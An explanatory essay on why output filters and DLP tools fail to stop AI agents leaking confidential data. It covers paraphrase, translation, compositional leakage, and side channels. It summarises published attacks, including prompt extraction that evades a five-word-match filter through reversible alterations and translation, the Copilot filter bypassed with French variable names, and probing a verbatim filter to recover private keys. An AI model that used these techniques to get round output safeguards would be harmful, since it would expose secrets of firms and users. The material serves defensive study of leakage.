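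A theorem called the data-processing inequality says that processing data cannot add information about its source. Let C be the agent's context. If the secret can affect the output only through the context, then I(S; O) ≤ I(S; C). The recipient cannot learn more about the secret than the context contains. Combining this with the limit from the previous section gives

I(S; O) ≤ the smaller of I(S; C) and log₂ N,

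where N is now the number of different things the recipient could observe over the whole exchange.

Suppose Northgate replaces the API key with a placeholder before any text reaches the agent. The context then contains no information about the key, so nothing the agent writes can reveal it, even if an attacker dictates every word. If the context includes the key's last four hexadecimal digits, the agent's messages can reveal at most 16 bits of information about the key, however long they are. A firm can keep the key out of the context with a credential broker, which uses the key on the agent's behalf. It can also use egress control to limit which outsiders can observe the agent's outputs.

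The inequality holds only if the secret can reach the model's output solely through the context. If Northgate had trained the model on its internal memos, for instance, the model could reveal the deal without opening the file.

The filter can also leak the secret itself. Suppose the agent has never seen the code name Cormorant, but the filter blocks the word. An outsider who suspects that the code name is a seabird asks the agent to send ten names of seabirds, one per email. Nine emails arrive, and the missing name is the code name. Sabelfeld and Sands, in *Declassification*, point out a similar leak in password checks, where even a failed attempt reveals that the guess was wrong. The risk is negligible for a random 256-bit key, which nobody could guess, but real for names, dates and prices.

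Mutual information is also an average, so it can hide a rare but serious leak. An agent that prints the whole 256-bit API key in one run out of a thousand, and otherwise reveals nothing, leaks only 0.256 bits per run on average. A fixed list of outputs also gives some protection against such leaks, because N possible outputs can raise a recipient's chance of guessing the secret on the first try by a factor of at most N. With sixteen possible replies, that chance rises from 1 in 2²⁵⁶ to at most 1 in 2²⁵².

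### Why some information has to get out

Strict noninterference would prevent Northgate's agent from doing much of its work. To book the press room, for example, it has to give the hotel a date that comes from the memo. Costa and colleagues reject noninterference for agents because, in their view, it would in effect forbid an agent to take any publicly visible action after reading confidential data. They settle for a weaker condition, explicit secrecy, which stops the agent from passing secret data on directly but does not cover what an observer can infer from its choice of actions. The hotel might still infer from the booking that Northgate has something to announce.

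Older systems face the same difficulty. Sabelfeld and Sands give the example of a salary database that must publish an average. The average depends on every salary, so publishing it violates noninterference, but a statistics office may need the figure. The solution is declassification, a deliberate and authorised release of information derived from a secret. Goguen and Meseguer allowed for such releases in 1982, under the name "downgrading".

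Declassification can be defined as precisely as noninterference. Let d(s) be the fact about the secret s that the firm has decided to release. The recipient must see the same distribution of outputs for any two secrets with the same value of d. In an example from Sabelfeld and Sands, an observer may learn only whether a secret number is even or odd, so the distribution of outputs may differ between 4 and 5 but must be the same for 4 and 6.

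Northgate might let the agent tell the hotel only the date. We can test the agent's emails by comparing the Cormorant memo with one about a Danish software company that Northgate will also announce on 14 March. "We need the press room on 14 March" would be the same with both memos, so it meets the condition. The email about a Norwegian sensor manufacturer would not be the same, so it fails. If the date could be any day of the year, the permitted release is at most log₂ 365 ≈ 8.5 bits.

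Sabelfeld and Sands argue that a policy should consider what information a system releases, who controls the release, where in the system it happens, and when. Northgate could specify that the hotel receives only the date, through the booking system, after the head of communications has approved the release and both companies have signed the contract.

Leaving out one of these can defeat the policy. Sabelfeld and Sands describe a shop that may reveal up to four digits of a customer's card number with each purchase. If the policy does not specify who chooses the digits, an attacker can ask for different ones each time and obtain a 16-digit number in four purchases, with every release following the rule. Goguen and Meseguer expressly left out of their approach the related problem of people inferring unauthorised information from information they are authorised to have.

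These definitions also ignore how hard it is to extract information. Suppose a policy permits a program to release the hash of a password. If no other password has the same hash, the hash determines the password, even if nobody can work it out in practice. Sabelfeld and Sands show that one well-known definition would therefore accept a program that publishes the password itself. A firm that wants to release hashes or encrypted text needs a separate argument about how hard they are to reverse.

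A trusted component also has to carry out the release. Rushby describes a policy under which top-secret information can reach people with lower clearance only through such a component, the Downgrader. The policy controls the route, but the designers still have to decide what the Downgrader may let through. If Northgate gave this job to its pattern-based filter, every message without a forbidden string would count as an authorised release, including the email about the Norwegian sensor manufacturer. A booking form with a date field and no room for comments would be safer, provided an ordinary program copied the date from the memo. If the agent filled in the field, it could enter a false date as a code for something else.

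## Why do paraphrases and summaries pass?

A document fingerprint stores runs of consecutive words, so a filter that uses one can recognise a passage only if some of those runs survive. A few edits can destroy all of them. Suppose the Cormorant memo also contains this sentence of 20 words:

"Northgate will announce the purchase on 14 March and expects Halden's founders to remain with the company throughout the transition."

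A filter that works with five-word runs stores 20 − 5 + 1 = 16 hashes for this sentence. The first covers words 1 to 5, the second covers words 2 to 6, and the last covers words 16 to 20. Every one of these runs contains exactly one of the words in positions 5, 10, 15 and 20. Now suppose the agent replaces those four words while polishing the text:

"Northgate will announce the acquisition on 14 March and wants Halden's founders to remain at the company throughout the handover."

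The reader still learns the buyer, the target and the date, and 16 of the 20 words are the same. But no run of five words is intact, so no hash matches. Changing one word in a run produces an unrelated hash, so comparing hashes can't detect near matches. In general, a sentence of n words has n − k + 1 runs of k words, and changing every k-th word alters them all.

A filter that checks four-word runs would still find four of its 17 runs in the edited sentence. If it kept only a sample of its hashes, it might miss those four too, because every unchanged stretch is shorter than the eight words needed to guarantee a match in the earlier example.

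### A summary with nothing to match

The edited sentence resembles the original, but a summary doesn't have to. Suppose a trade association that includes Northgate's competitors asks its members for a one-line outlook to circulate. The agent reads the files that seem relevant, including the memo, and writes: "We expect to expand in Scandinavia this spring by taking over a local manufacturer of measuring instruments."

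This line contains no figure, company name or code name. The only word it shares with the two sentences quoted from the memo is "to". A competitor would still learn that Northgate is about to make an acquisition, in which region and industry, and roughly when, and could approach the few likely candidates with a rival offer before 14 March.

The agent reworded the memo in the course of ordinary work, and nobody had attacked it or asked it to get round a filter. Firms use agents to summarise documents, answer questions about them and adapt them for new readers, all of which involve rewording. The filter would have caught an agent that pasted the memo into the association's form, but that agent would have done the job badly. Translation has the same effect as rewording. "Northgate übernimmt Halden AS für 412 Millionen Dollar" reveals as much as the English sentence, but the longest run of text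 the two share is "Halden AS".

To block rewordings with a list, Northgate would have to write the list before the agent had written anything. In *Facts Without Rules* (2026), a study of what agents pass on when they hand a task to one another, the researchers compiled their list of forbidden phrases and variants afterwards, by reading and labelling all 144 outputs that one model had produced in an experiment. The list was therefore complete for those outputs, but the researchers did not assume that it would be complete for others. They added a language model as a second judge because exact matching cannot detect paraphrases.

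### A filter that never misses a stored sequence

*Preventing Generation of Verbatim Memorization in Language Models* (Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) tested whether existing filters fail because they are badly made. The paper studied memorisation, the tendency of language models to reproduce passages from their training text, using a filter that never misses an exact copy. The training text was public, so the experiment did not involve real secrets or agents, but it does show how much gets past such a filter.

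A model produces text one token at a time by assigning a probability to every possible next token. Before the model adds a token, the filter, called MemFree, checks whether it would complete a ten-token sequence on a stored list. If it would, MemFree rules that token out and the model has to choose another, so the model cannot output any sequence on the list. The list contained every ten-token sequence that occurred at least ten times in the Pile, a public 825-gigabyte text collection. To save space, Ippolito and colleagues kept the list in a Bloom filter, a compact data structure that never misses a stored sequence but wrongly reports a match for about 1% of other sequences.

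The researchers tested MemFree on four GPT-Neo models, which were trained on the Pile and range from 125 million to 6 billion parameters. For each of 30,000 strings from the Pile, a model received the first 50 tokens and wrote the next 50. The researchers compared this output with the real continuation using BLEU, a score from 0 to 1 that reflects how many sequences of one to four words two texts have in common. They counted anything above 0.75 as a copy. They chose this threshold by reading examples, and they warn that it may count too many copies or too few.

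The filter reduced the number of continuations the largest model reproduced word for word from more than 12,000 to four, and those four were too rare in the Pile to be on the list. It also made the outputs less similar to the originals on average, at every model size.

The model still produced near-copies. In one passage about hunting, the filter ruled out "Wildlife", so the model wrote "Wildife". Elsewhere "claim" became "claims", and after the filter rejected both "said" and "replied", the model wrote "answered". Many of the closest copies were lists of numbers. In most cases, the model had to change fewer than five of the 50 tokens.

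The fingerprint calculation also applies here, with runs of ten tokens instead of five. A changed token breaks every ten-token sequence that includes it, so the model can return to the original wording until it is about to complete ten original tokens in a row. Only then does it need to change another token.

No one had prompted the models to evade the filter, and doing so required no intention, although Ippolito and colleagues describe them as "cheating" (their quotation marks). The model was still predicting the same passage. When the filter removed the most likely token, the model often chose a synonym, a misspelling or a different punctuation mark, then continued the passage as before. Northgate's filter inspects finished messages instead, but an agent that rewords a blocked email can produce much the same result.

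### Copilot and the French variable names

GitHub's commercial coding assistant, Copilot, had a filter of this kind, which users could turn on to block suggestions that matched about 150 characters of public code. Ippolito and colleagues tested it with a well-known function from the video game Quake that quickly calculates an inverse square root. When they supplied the original opening lines, Copilot stopped before completing the function. When they supplied opening lines with French variable names, Copilot completed the same algorithm with French names, and the filter let it through. Variable names don't affect what a program calculates, so the user still got a working version of the function.

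Copilot also produced near-copies when prompted with unaltered passages of widely duplicated text. These differed from the originals in capitalization, small errors or spacing, although GitHub's documentation said the filter ignored spacing. GitHub may have improved the filter since 2022. Some of these gaps are easy to close, because a program can convert text to lower case, remove spaces and standardize variable names before comparing it.

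Prose is hard to standardise because no simple rule converts "taking over a local manufacturer of measuring instruments" into "will buy Halden AS". Ippolito and colleagues point out that developers cannot anticipate every style in which a model might restate a text, and they expect the problem to grow as models improve. They suggest borrowing from plagiarism detection, which already looks for paraphrases, but that requires judging a text's meaning instead of matching its words.

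### Word-run filters against deliberate extraction

Many companies keep their system prompts secret. A system prompt is the set of instructions a model receives before the user's first message. In *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models*, Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito (2023) tested a filter of this kind, which returned an empty reply whenever the output shared five consecutive words with the system prompt. Their basic attack asked the model to repeat its instructions. The filter reduced this attack's success rate to 0% on all three models for which they report the result, including GPT-4.

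They then told three models to alter the output in ways the attacker could reverse. An attack succeeded if it recovered at least 90% of the prompt's tokens. The table gives the range of success rates over three collections of prompts.

| Model | Basic attack, no filter | Altered output, with filter |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca, 7 billion parameters | 54–78% | 0–0.2% |
| Vicuna, 33 billion | 85–98% | 24–46% |
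| Llama 2, 70 billion | 92–99.8% | 68–80% |

The attack usually succeeded with the largest model. The filter appeared to work with the smallest model, but much of that protection came from the model's inability to follow the instructions for altering its output. All three models date from 2023, and current models can follow far more complicated instructions.

Translation also worked. Zhang and colleagues obtained what seems to be the system prompt of Bing Chat, Microsoft's chatbot at the time, through a Japanese translation. The same request failed in English, probably because a filter blocked verbatim copies, although the researchers could not inspect Microsoft's system to confirm this.

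*Data Extraction Attacks in Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Backdoors* (2024) compares verbatim and paraphrased extraction from models that look up documents before they answer. The researchers tested a filter that blocked any output whose similarity to the source text exceeded 95%. It cut the success rate of verbatim extraction from 97% to zero, but that of paraphrased extraction only from 65.4% to 43%. The experiment used one small model and one set of medical texts, but the results match the pattern that the fingerprint calculation predicts.

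### How often do agents reword?

Recent studies of agents disagree about how common reworded leaks are. El Yagoubi and colleagues classed 82% of the leaks they analysed as rewordings. In one example, a model wrote that an account balance exceeded $50,000 instead of giving the exact amount. On a test set of 1,000 text segments, a search for planted marker strings found 8% of the leaks, and adding patterns for standard identifiers, such as social security numbers, raised the share to 18%. The comparison did not include matching against fingerprints of the source records, so a carefully configured DLP product might have found more.

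Other studies, however, found that many leaks are literal copies. In *Observable Channels, Not Just Storage* (2026), annotators labelled 200 agent outputs and found leaks in 100 of them. Of these, 88 contained an exact match and only 12 revealed meaning without one. In *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel*, Ogundoyin and Ikram (2026) reused 485 of El Yagoubi and colleagues' scenarios. Exact or structured matching settled 57.5% of their 122,220 checks. Another 29.9% needed a language model as judge, and only 32 of 299 such cases in a hand-labelled sample were leaks.

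The difference may be partly due to where each study looked. Ogundoyin and Ikram included tool arguments and shared memory, where a value often has its own field and can be copied exactly. They note that models often paraphrase in messages and final answers because they retell the task in their own words. An email from Northgate's agent to a hotel is closer to these messages and answers.

The type of secret also affects how often it leaks. In one of Ogundoyin and Ikram's experiments, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash leaked structured identifiers, such as account numbers, to unauthorized agents in 0% to 3.7% of cases, depending on the identifier. It leaked confidential strategy in 27.6% of cases and internal notes in 36.4%. Strategy and notes, like the Cormorant memo, have no standard format for a filter to match.

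Published tests of commercial DLP products on summaries or translations seem to be rare. The nearest equivalent is Ogundoyin and Ikram's test of Presidio, an open-source tool that detects predefined types of personal data. In their evaluation, Presidio cut the disclosure rate from 96.7% to 35.5%, which would help a firm a lot but still leaves many disclosures. El Yagoubi and colleagues report that an output sanitiser cut leaks in final answers from 48% to 1% in a set of scenarios without attackers. This result is hard to reconcile with their finding that most leaks are rewordings, unless the sanitiser did more than match patterns.

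### The cost of a lower threshold

Changing four words can defeat a fingerprint, so an administrator might set the filter to match shorter runs of words. This makes the filter harder to evade with light editing. The table shows the effect on the 20-word sentence from the memo.

| Length of run | Runs in the sentence | Fewest changed words that break them all | A run that harmless mail might contain |
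|---|---|---|---|
| 8 words | 13 | 2 | "to remain with the company throughout the transition" |
| 5 words | 16 | 4 | "remain with the company throughout" |
| 4 words | 17 | 5 | "remain with the company" |
| 3 words | 18 | 6 | "on 14 March" |
| 2 words | 19 | 10 | "will announce" |
| 1 word | 20 | 20 | "the" |

Shorter runs of words turn up more often in messages unrelated to the memo. If the filter matched runs of three words, it would stop an invitation to lunch on 14 March. The administrator could require several matches before the filter acts, but then a message that repeats only one or two phrases from the memo would pass.

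Ordinary writing can match stored text even when the filter looks for longer sequences. Ippolito and colleagues checked how often MemFree's list of ten-token sequences, each about seven or eight English words long, would interfere with standard writing tasks. Among reference summaries of US bills, 88.6% contained at least one blocked sequence. Only 3% of the individual sequences matched, and about a third of those matches were probably Bloom filter errors, but a long text contains many sequences that could match. The genuine matches included the names of laws, such as the Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974, which are hard to avoid in a summary. Ippolito and colleagues note that using shorter sequences would block even more correct answers.

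Northgate's filter would raise far fewer false alarms with one memo than MemFree did with 825 gigabytes of text. It would raise more if the firm fingerprinted thousands of contracts, because it would then store every standard clause in them.

The administrator could instead keep the same run length and lower the share of a document that must match. Microsoft's lowest setting is 30%, which a short extract from a long memo might not reach. A lower setting would catch more extracts, but also more messages that repeat only a letterhead or a legal notice.

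Neither change helps the filter catch the line the agent wrote for the trade association. The line has no two consecutive words in common with the quoted sentences, so its matching share is zero at every setting above a single word. At a single word, the filter could stop the line only by blocking messages that contain the word "to".

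## How do harmless-looking disclosures add up to a secret?

Northgate's agent is arranging a launch event and sends three emails to an events agency in one week. The first asks for a Norwegian menu for the firm's new colleagues. The second asks for display tables that can hold sensors, which the new colleagues make. The third asks for coaches for all of the new company's roughly 300 staff. Northgate might reasonably allow each of these details to be shared, since each fits many companies.

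Someone at the agency who has heard that Northgate is about to buy a company could start from a list of 400 possible targets. "Norwegian" narrows the list to 40, "makes sensors" to 5, and "about 300 staff" to Halden AS alone. The three remarks supply log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits, log₂ 8 = 3 bits and log₂ 5 ≈ 2.3 bits, which add up to the log₂ 400 ≈ 8.6 bits needed to pick one company out of 400. The earlier email to the hotel gave away similar facts in a single message, but these remarks are in separate emails, so a filter that inspects one email at a time never checks all three together. Even a filter that interpreted every email correctly, and blocked any that revealed more than four bits, would pass them all.

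Lowering the threshold to zero would not solve the problem. Suppose the agent emails the agency that the announcement will come nine days after the chief executive's birthday lunch, and mentions in a later email that the lunch is on 5 March. A reader who knows neither date and considers every day of the year equally likely for the lunch learns nothing about the announcement date from the first email alone, and the second doesn't mention the announcement. Each email therefore has zero mutual information with the announcement date, but together they reveal that it is 14 March, which is log₂ 365 ≈ 8.5 bits of information.

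Lahjouji and Colaco call this compositional leakage, a disclosure that occurs only when someone combines two or more responses. They distinguish it from inference, where a reader can deduce something unstated from a single response. They consider composition the risk most specific to agents and the one that step-by-step controls address least. An agent planning an event may write dozens of messages from the same few files, and one with memory can carry facts from one session into the next.

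### Two permitted totals and one salary

Database designers faced the same problem in the 1970s. A statistical database provides figures about groups, such as the total salary of a department, but is supposed to keep individual records confidential. *The Tracker* (Denning, Denning and Schwartz, 1979) showed that refusing questions about very small groups, which many designers had thought was enough, could not alone protect those records.

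The paper's example is a database of 12 employees at a fictional university college. The program refuses any question about fewer than two people or more than ten. Without the upper limit, an attacker could find one person's salary by subtracting the total for the other 11 from the total for all 12. The attacker wants to know the salary of Dodd, the only female computer science professor. The program would refuse a direct question because it covers only one person, so the attacker asks for the total salary of all women, which is $90,000 for five people, and then for the total of all women who are not computer science professors, which is $75,000 for four people. The program answers both questions, and the difference of $15,000 is Dodd's salary.

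That attack needs a pair of questions tailored to Dodd. Denning and colleagues also found that a single group, which they call a general tracker, can be used against everybody in the database. If the program refuses questions about fewer than k people or more than n − k, any group with between 2k and n − 2k members can serve as a general tracker. Here k is 2 and n is 12, so the seven men qualify. The attacker asks for the total of "men or Dodd" ($119,000) and the total of "women or Dodd" ($90,000, since Dodd is one of the women). Together, these totals count Dodd twice and everyone else once. Subtracting the total for the whole college, $194,000, leaves Dodd's figure, $15,000.

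The attacker can get the college's total by asking two permitted questions, one about the men and one about the women, so the method requires no inside knowledge. Denning and colleagues conclude that almost all databases have a general tracker and that finding one is usually easy. Strict limits on group size would make a database useless for statistics and still leave the records exposed.

An agent that answers questions about company finances is open to the same attack. Suppose Northgate lets its agent discuss total spending on acquisitions but not individual deals. An investor asks for this year's planned total, which is $460 million, and then for the total outside Scandinavia, which is $48 million. If Halden AS is the only Scandinavian target, the difference, $412 million, is the price of that deal. Neither reply contains that number, so a filter that searches for it blocks neither reply.

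Denning and Schlorer explain in *Inference Controls for Statistical Databases* that harmless-looking statistics contain small traces of the underlying data, and that someone who correlates enough of them can infer facts about an individual. They discuss adding noise to the data as one remedy. This can work for totals, where a small error often does no harm, but it would not help with the press room, because the hotel needs the correct date.

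### Text with the names removed

The tracker requires exact numbers and a little algebra, but ordinary prose also narrows down the possibilities, and language models have made those clues easy to exploit. In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) gave nine models the comments of 520 Reddit users and asked them to infer eight attributes, including age, income and location. GPT-4 did best, with 85.5% of its first guesses correct. In one example, a commuter complains about waiting for a "hook turn" at a junction. GPT-4 identified this as a traffic manoeuvre particular to Melbourne and named the city.

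The researchers then ran the comments through a Microsoft tool that replaced the places, organisations, dates and numbers it detected with asterisks. GPT-4's accuracy on location fell from about 86% to about 55%. The tool helped most when users had stated an attribute outright. Across the attributes tested, accuracy fell from 85% to 44% on the easiest cases, but only from 78% to 64% on cases that human labellers had rated moderately hard.

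These models are now old, and current ones are probably better at such inferences. Researchers, not the users themselves, chose the "correct" answers after reading the same comments with some extra information, so the accuracy figures measure agreement with careful human readers.

*A False Sense of Privacy* (Xin, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2025) measured how much an attacker could learn from a collection of redacted records. The records were patient descriptions from medical exam questions. The simulated attacker knew three facts about a patient, worded differently from the record, and searched the collection for the best match. The search found the right record 92% of the time in the original text, and still 79% of the time after Microsoft's tool for removing personal identifiers had processed the descriptions.

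On the paper's scale, 74% of the information in the descriptions was still available to the attacker. The unredacted text scored 85%, so the tool had reduced the available information by only 11 percentage points.

Microsoft built the tool to remove names, addresses and similar identifiers, and it largely did so. It left the medical histories in place, as a hospital sharing records for research would want, but the details that make a record useful also make it recognisable.

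Xin and colleagues also tried a much stronger method. They trained a model to write artificial patient descriptions under differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any single record can affect the result. At the strictest setting, only about 8% of the original information remained available. But a second model that used these descriptions to answer the exam questions got 41% right, compared with 69% when it had the original descriptions and 44% when it had none. The artificial descriptions were worse than nothing. (The model that wrote them was GPT-2, which dates from 2019, so a newer one might preserve more of the useful content.)

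Brown, Lee and colleagues (2022) argue in *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* that nobody can specify what to remove from free text, because whether a passage is private depends on its context. They accept that redaction reduces the risk by some unknown amount, but reject the claim that it preserves privacy.

### How much has a recipient learned?

If no single message contains the secret, a firm needs some other way to measure a leak. Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, measure how far an exchange moves an attacker towards the right answer. Let p(before) be the probability that the attacker gives the right answer before the exchange, and p(after) the probability afterwards. The impermissible information leakage is

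p(after) × ln(p(after) / p(before)).

With the natural logarithm, the result is in nats, each worth about 1.44 bits. If the attacker's belief rises from 0.1 to 0.9, the leakage is 0.9 × ln 9 ≈ 1.98 nats. If it rises from 0.001 to 0.009, the leakage is 0.009 × ln 9 ≈ 0.02 nats. The belief grows ninefold in both cases, so the logarithm alone would be the same. Multiplying by p(after) gives more weight to the first case, where the attacker is confident enough to act on the secret, than to the second, where the attacker still thinks the truth very unlikely.

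The table applies the formula to the emails about the launch event, for a reader who starts with 400 equally likely companies.

| Remark | Companies left | Information | Belief in Halden AS | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 400 | 0 bits | 0.25% | 0 nats |
| "Norwegian" | 40 | 3.3 bits | 2.5% | 0.06 nats |
| "Makes sensors" | 5 | 3 bits | 20% | 0.42 nats |
| "About 300 staff" | 1 | 2.3 bits | 100% | 1.61 nats |
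| All three, scored as one exchange | 1 | 8.6 bits | 100% | 5.99 nats |

"Norwegian" eliminates 360 companies, more than the other two remarks together, but it has the lowest score because the reader is still far from certain. The three separate scores add up to 2.08 nats, about a third of the score for the whole exchange, so a filter that scored each email against the reader's latest beliefs and kept a running total would badly understate the leak.

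Glukhov and colleagues define their safety condition for the whole exchange. A system meets a leakage bound of ε over k interactions if the expected leakage is at most ε, even when the attacker asks the k questions that reveal the most. The condition must hold for every attacker in a specified set, each with different initial beliefs.

Limiting each answer's leakage to ε does not achieve this. Glukhov and colleagues prove that k such answers can leak up to kε, plus a term for how much the answers depend on one another. The extra term is zero if, for example, the answers are independent once the secret is fixed. It can also be the whole leak, as with the birthday lunch. Neither of those emails leaks anything alone, so kε is zero, but someone who reads both learns the exact date.

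They also show how much such a bound can reduce a system's usefulness. One filter that satisfies the bound for a single answer passes the model's reply with probability t and otherwise returns an empty one. If the worst question could draw out 2 nats and the limit is 0.1 nats, t is 0.1 / 2 = 5%. The filter then withholds 19 replies out of 20, and the system's usefulness falls to 5% of what it was. Keeping ten independent replies to 0.1 nats in total would require t to fall to 0.5%.

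This filter withholds harmless replies as readily as harmful ones, but a further theorem limits what an honest user can learn through any filter that meets the bound. The limit is ε plus an allowance, which is large if the user's question has little to do with the secret, or if the replies steer an attacker towards conclusions that the firm does not mind them reaching. Someone who asks Northgate about its opening hours may therefore lose nothing. The hotel is worse off, because it needs the same date that the journalist is after. A filter that cannot tell the hotel from the journalist has to withhold the date from both.

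Glukhov and colleagues found in an experiment that individually acceptable answers added up to knowledge a model was supposed to withhold.

### A blocked message is also a disclosure

A filter can leak a secret through the messages it blocks as well as those it passes, as in the earlier example of the missing seabird. The danger is greatest when a firm builds the filter from the secrets themselves, because what the filter blocks then depends on what the secrets are.

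*Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* (Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues, 2023) turns this into a practical attack on the kind of verbatim filter that Ippolito and colleagues had tested. Such a filter stops a model from completing any sequence the filter has stored. To test whether it has stored the sequence ABCD, an attacker gives the model the text "ABCD ABCD ABCD ABC", which any capable model will continue with D. If D appears, the filter has not stored ABCD. Any other output almost certainly means that the filter blocked D because ABCD is stored.

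To extract a private key, an attacker starts with the header line that all keys of that type share and tries every possible next token. The token that the model cannot write is the next piece of the key. She adds it to the text and repeats. If a wrong token looks right, she soon reaches a point where no continuation is blocked and goes back.

The researchers tested this on three GPT-Neo models. They put 1,000 private keys into a simulated filter but did not train the models on them, so the models contained no information about the keys. The attack recovered about 90% of the keys and needed an average of roughly 340,000 queries per key.

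If a filter confirmed Northgate's 64-digit hexadecimal API key one digit at a time, an attacker would need at most 16 × 64 = 1,024 guesses. At one query per second, that would take about 17 minutes. Guessing the whole key at once would be hopeless, because it could take up to 16⁶⁴ guesses. The attack works because the filter confirms each digit separately, so the numbers of guesses add up instead of multiplying.

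A query limit would slow the attack, and the keys in the experiment were planted. However, Debenedetti and colleagues also obtained information from GitHub's real Copilot filter without knowing how it worked. They asked Copilot to reproduce code that programmers had added to a popular open-source library at various times. With the filter on, Copilot could reproduce all of the code added after October 2021, but not all of the earlier code. They inferred that GitHub had last collected its training data around that month.

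Some of Northgate's rules reveal more than others about the secrets they protect. The regular expression for the API key blocks every string in the right format, whether or not it is a real key, so a block reveals nothing about the real one. An exact-match rule that stores only a hash of the complete key would confirm a correct guess, but nobody can guess 256 random bits.

The memo's fingerprint is much riskier. Suppose the filter stores every four-word run and blocks any email that contains one of them. An outsider persuades the agent to email her short test phrases. She guesses that the memo contains "Northgate will buy" and requests an email with those words followed by each of the 400 company names in turn. Only the email with "Halden" fails to arrive. She then tries "Halden AS for $1", "Halden AS for $2" and so on, and reaches the price after 412 attempts. Wrong guesses match nothing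 and trigger no alert, so Northgate's log would contain only two entries, one for the company's name and one for the price.

If Northgate set the filter to alert instead of block, every test phrase would arrive, so the outsider would learn nothing from the filter. But it would also let through any email that copied the memo.

### Refusals that anyone could predict

Database research on query auditing offers a remedy for leaks through refusals. In query auditing, a program called an auditor decides whether a database should answer each question. Shmatikov, in the university lecture *Query Auditing*, describes the auditor's problem as determining whether the answer to a new question, combined with all earlier answers, would reveal something. An offline auditor checks a finished series of questions and answers for breaches. An online auditor has to decide about each question as it arrives, and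 may refuse to answer.

Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim (2005), in *Simulatable auditing*, pointed out that an online auditor can fail if it uses an offline auditor to refuse any answer that would complete a breach, because the refusals themselves may leak information.

Suppose Northgate is also buying three small firms and has told a journalist that they cost $30 million in total. She asks for the highest of the three prices. If each firm costs $10 million, the answer would reveal all three prices, because no price could be below $10 million without another being above it. The auditor therefore refuses. If the prices were $8 million, $10 million and $12 million, the auditor would answer "$12 million", because that would not reveal any firm's price. If the journalist knows how the auditor works, she can conclude from the refusal that each firm costs $10 million.

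Kenthapadi and colleagues require the auditor to decide whether to answer a new question without considering its true answer. The auditor may use only the new question and the earlier questions and answers. Anyone who has followed the exchange could then work out, or simulate, the auditor's decision in advance, so the journalist would learn nothing new from a refusal.

In the example, the auditor must check whether any set of prices that adds up to $30 million would make the answer revealing. Three equal prices would, so it must refuse whatever the real prices are. The drawback is that it also refuses when the prices are $8 million, $10 million and $12 million, although the answer would have been harmless.

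The order of the questions matters too. If the journalist had asked for the highest price first, the auditor could have answered, but it would then have had to refuse the total. If the highest price is $12 million, a total of $36 million would reveal that all three prices are $12 million. An unimportant early question can therefore block a more important later one. *Statistical Database Auditing Without Query Denial Threat* describes an auditor that handles sums, maximums, minimums and deviations together without revealing information through its refusals, but it works on numerical queries, not prose.

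Companies already follow the same principle when they decline to comment on any rumour about an acquisition, true or false. If a spokesperson denied only the false rumours, each refusal to comment would confirm a deal. Northgate could give its agent a similar rule and apply it to the journalist's question before the agent opens the memo. The agent would then refuse to discuss acquisitions even when Northgate was buying nothing, and could not correct a damaging false rumour.

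An ordinary output filter cannot meet this requirement when the agent has read the memo, because the filter's decision depends on the finished reply, which may itself depend on the secret.

### Could the filter keep a history?

An auditor keeps a record of its earlier answers, and a filter for agents could similarly record what each recipient has learned and block any message that would reveal the secret when combined with earlier ones. This would address a real gap. *Secure Databases* (Dobkin, Jones and Lipton, 1979) observed that even the sophisticated access controls of the time took no account of what a system had already given out. With a record of the first two emails to the events agency, a capable filter could have stopped the request for coaches for 300 people. Such a filter would prevent some careless leaks, and a firm might well find it worthwhile.

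A guarantee would require much more. The filter would first need information about what each recipient already knew. An employee of the agency who starts with 400 companies needs all three remarks. A rival who has already heard that Northgate is looking at Norwegian sensor makers starts with five and needs only the number of staff. Glukhov and colleagues' bound covers only the starting beliefs that someone has specified, and Northgate can't list everything that competitors, suppliers and journalists have heard.

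Recipients can also share what they know. Suppose the agent orders the menu from a caterer, the tables from a furniture company and the coaches from a transport company. If the filter kept a separate history for each supplier, each history would contain one harmless remark, but the three suppliers will meet at the event. To be safe, the filter would have to treat all outsiders as a single recipient. Ordering a Norwegian menu would then reduce how much the agent could tell everyone else, and the filter might stop it from telling the transport company how many coaches to send.

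A shared history can also leak information. Debenedetti and colleagues tested a defence for image classifiers that stores a fingerprint of every user's queries and rejects any new query that closely resembles an old one. They submitted 2,000 images, half of which other users had already submitted, and used the rejections to identify that half without error. A separate history for each user would avoid this leak, but an attacker could then spread the queries over several accounts. In Northgate's case, an outsider whose harmless request was refused could infer that the agent had already told someone else a related fact.

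The history would also have to include every channel, even those the filter does not inspect. Northgate's employees talk to suppliers on the phone, and Halden AS may have agents of its own. A remark that reaches the recipient by any of these routes changes what the next email reveals, but the filter has no record of it. Lahjouji and Colaco list accounting for privacy across a whole session as an open problem even for differential privacy, where each release, unlike a free-text message, has a known numerical privacy loss.

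A filter could avoid having to know what recipients believe by keeping a running total of the maximum number of bits each message might carry, calculated as before, and stopping when the total reaches a limit. This is sound as long as the total includes every channel and every recipient. With free text, however, a single email would exceed any useful limit. Even with Northgate's sixteen prepared replies, three messages could carry 12 bits, which is more than the 8.6 needed to name Halden AS.

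## Why can a filter not recognise encoded information?

Even a filter with a complete record of what each recipient has learned must be able to read the next message. This is difficult because software constantly rewrites information in other forms, using rules called encodings. Most encodings exist for convenience and hide nothing from a recipient with ordinary software, but they change the characters that a pattern is meant to match.

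### Innocent encodings

A web address cannot contain spaces, so software replaces each one with "%20". If Northgate's agent emails the hotel a link to a shared folder called "Project Cormorant", the link ends in "Project%20Cormorant". A keyword rule that matches only whole words misses the code name, because the character before the "C" is now a zero instead of a space. The hyphen fault that Mishra found in credential rules had a similar cause. Encoding can also disrupt fingerprint matching. "Halden AS for $412 million" becomes "Halden%20AS%20for%20%24412%20million", and a filter that splits text at punctuation marks extracts 24412 instead of 412.

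File formats change the stored text more. A Word document is a compressed archive, and compression replaces repeated sequences with short references to earlier ones. The stored bytes may not contain "Cormorant", although Word will display it. Excel stores a date as a count of days from the start of 1900, so if Northgate plans its announcement for 14 March 2027, the spreadsheet contains 46460. If the agent turns the timetable into a picture, the file stores coloured dots instead of letters.

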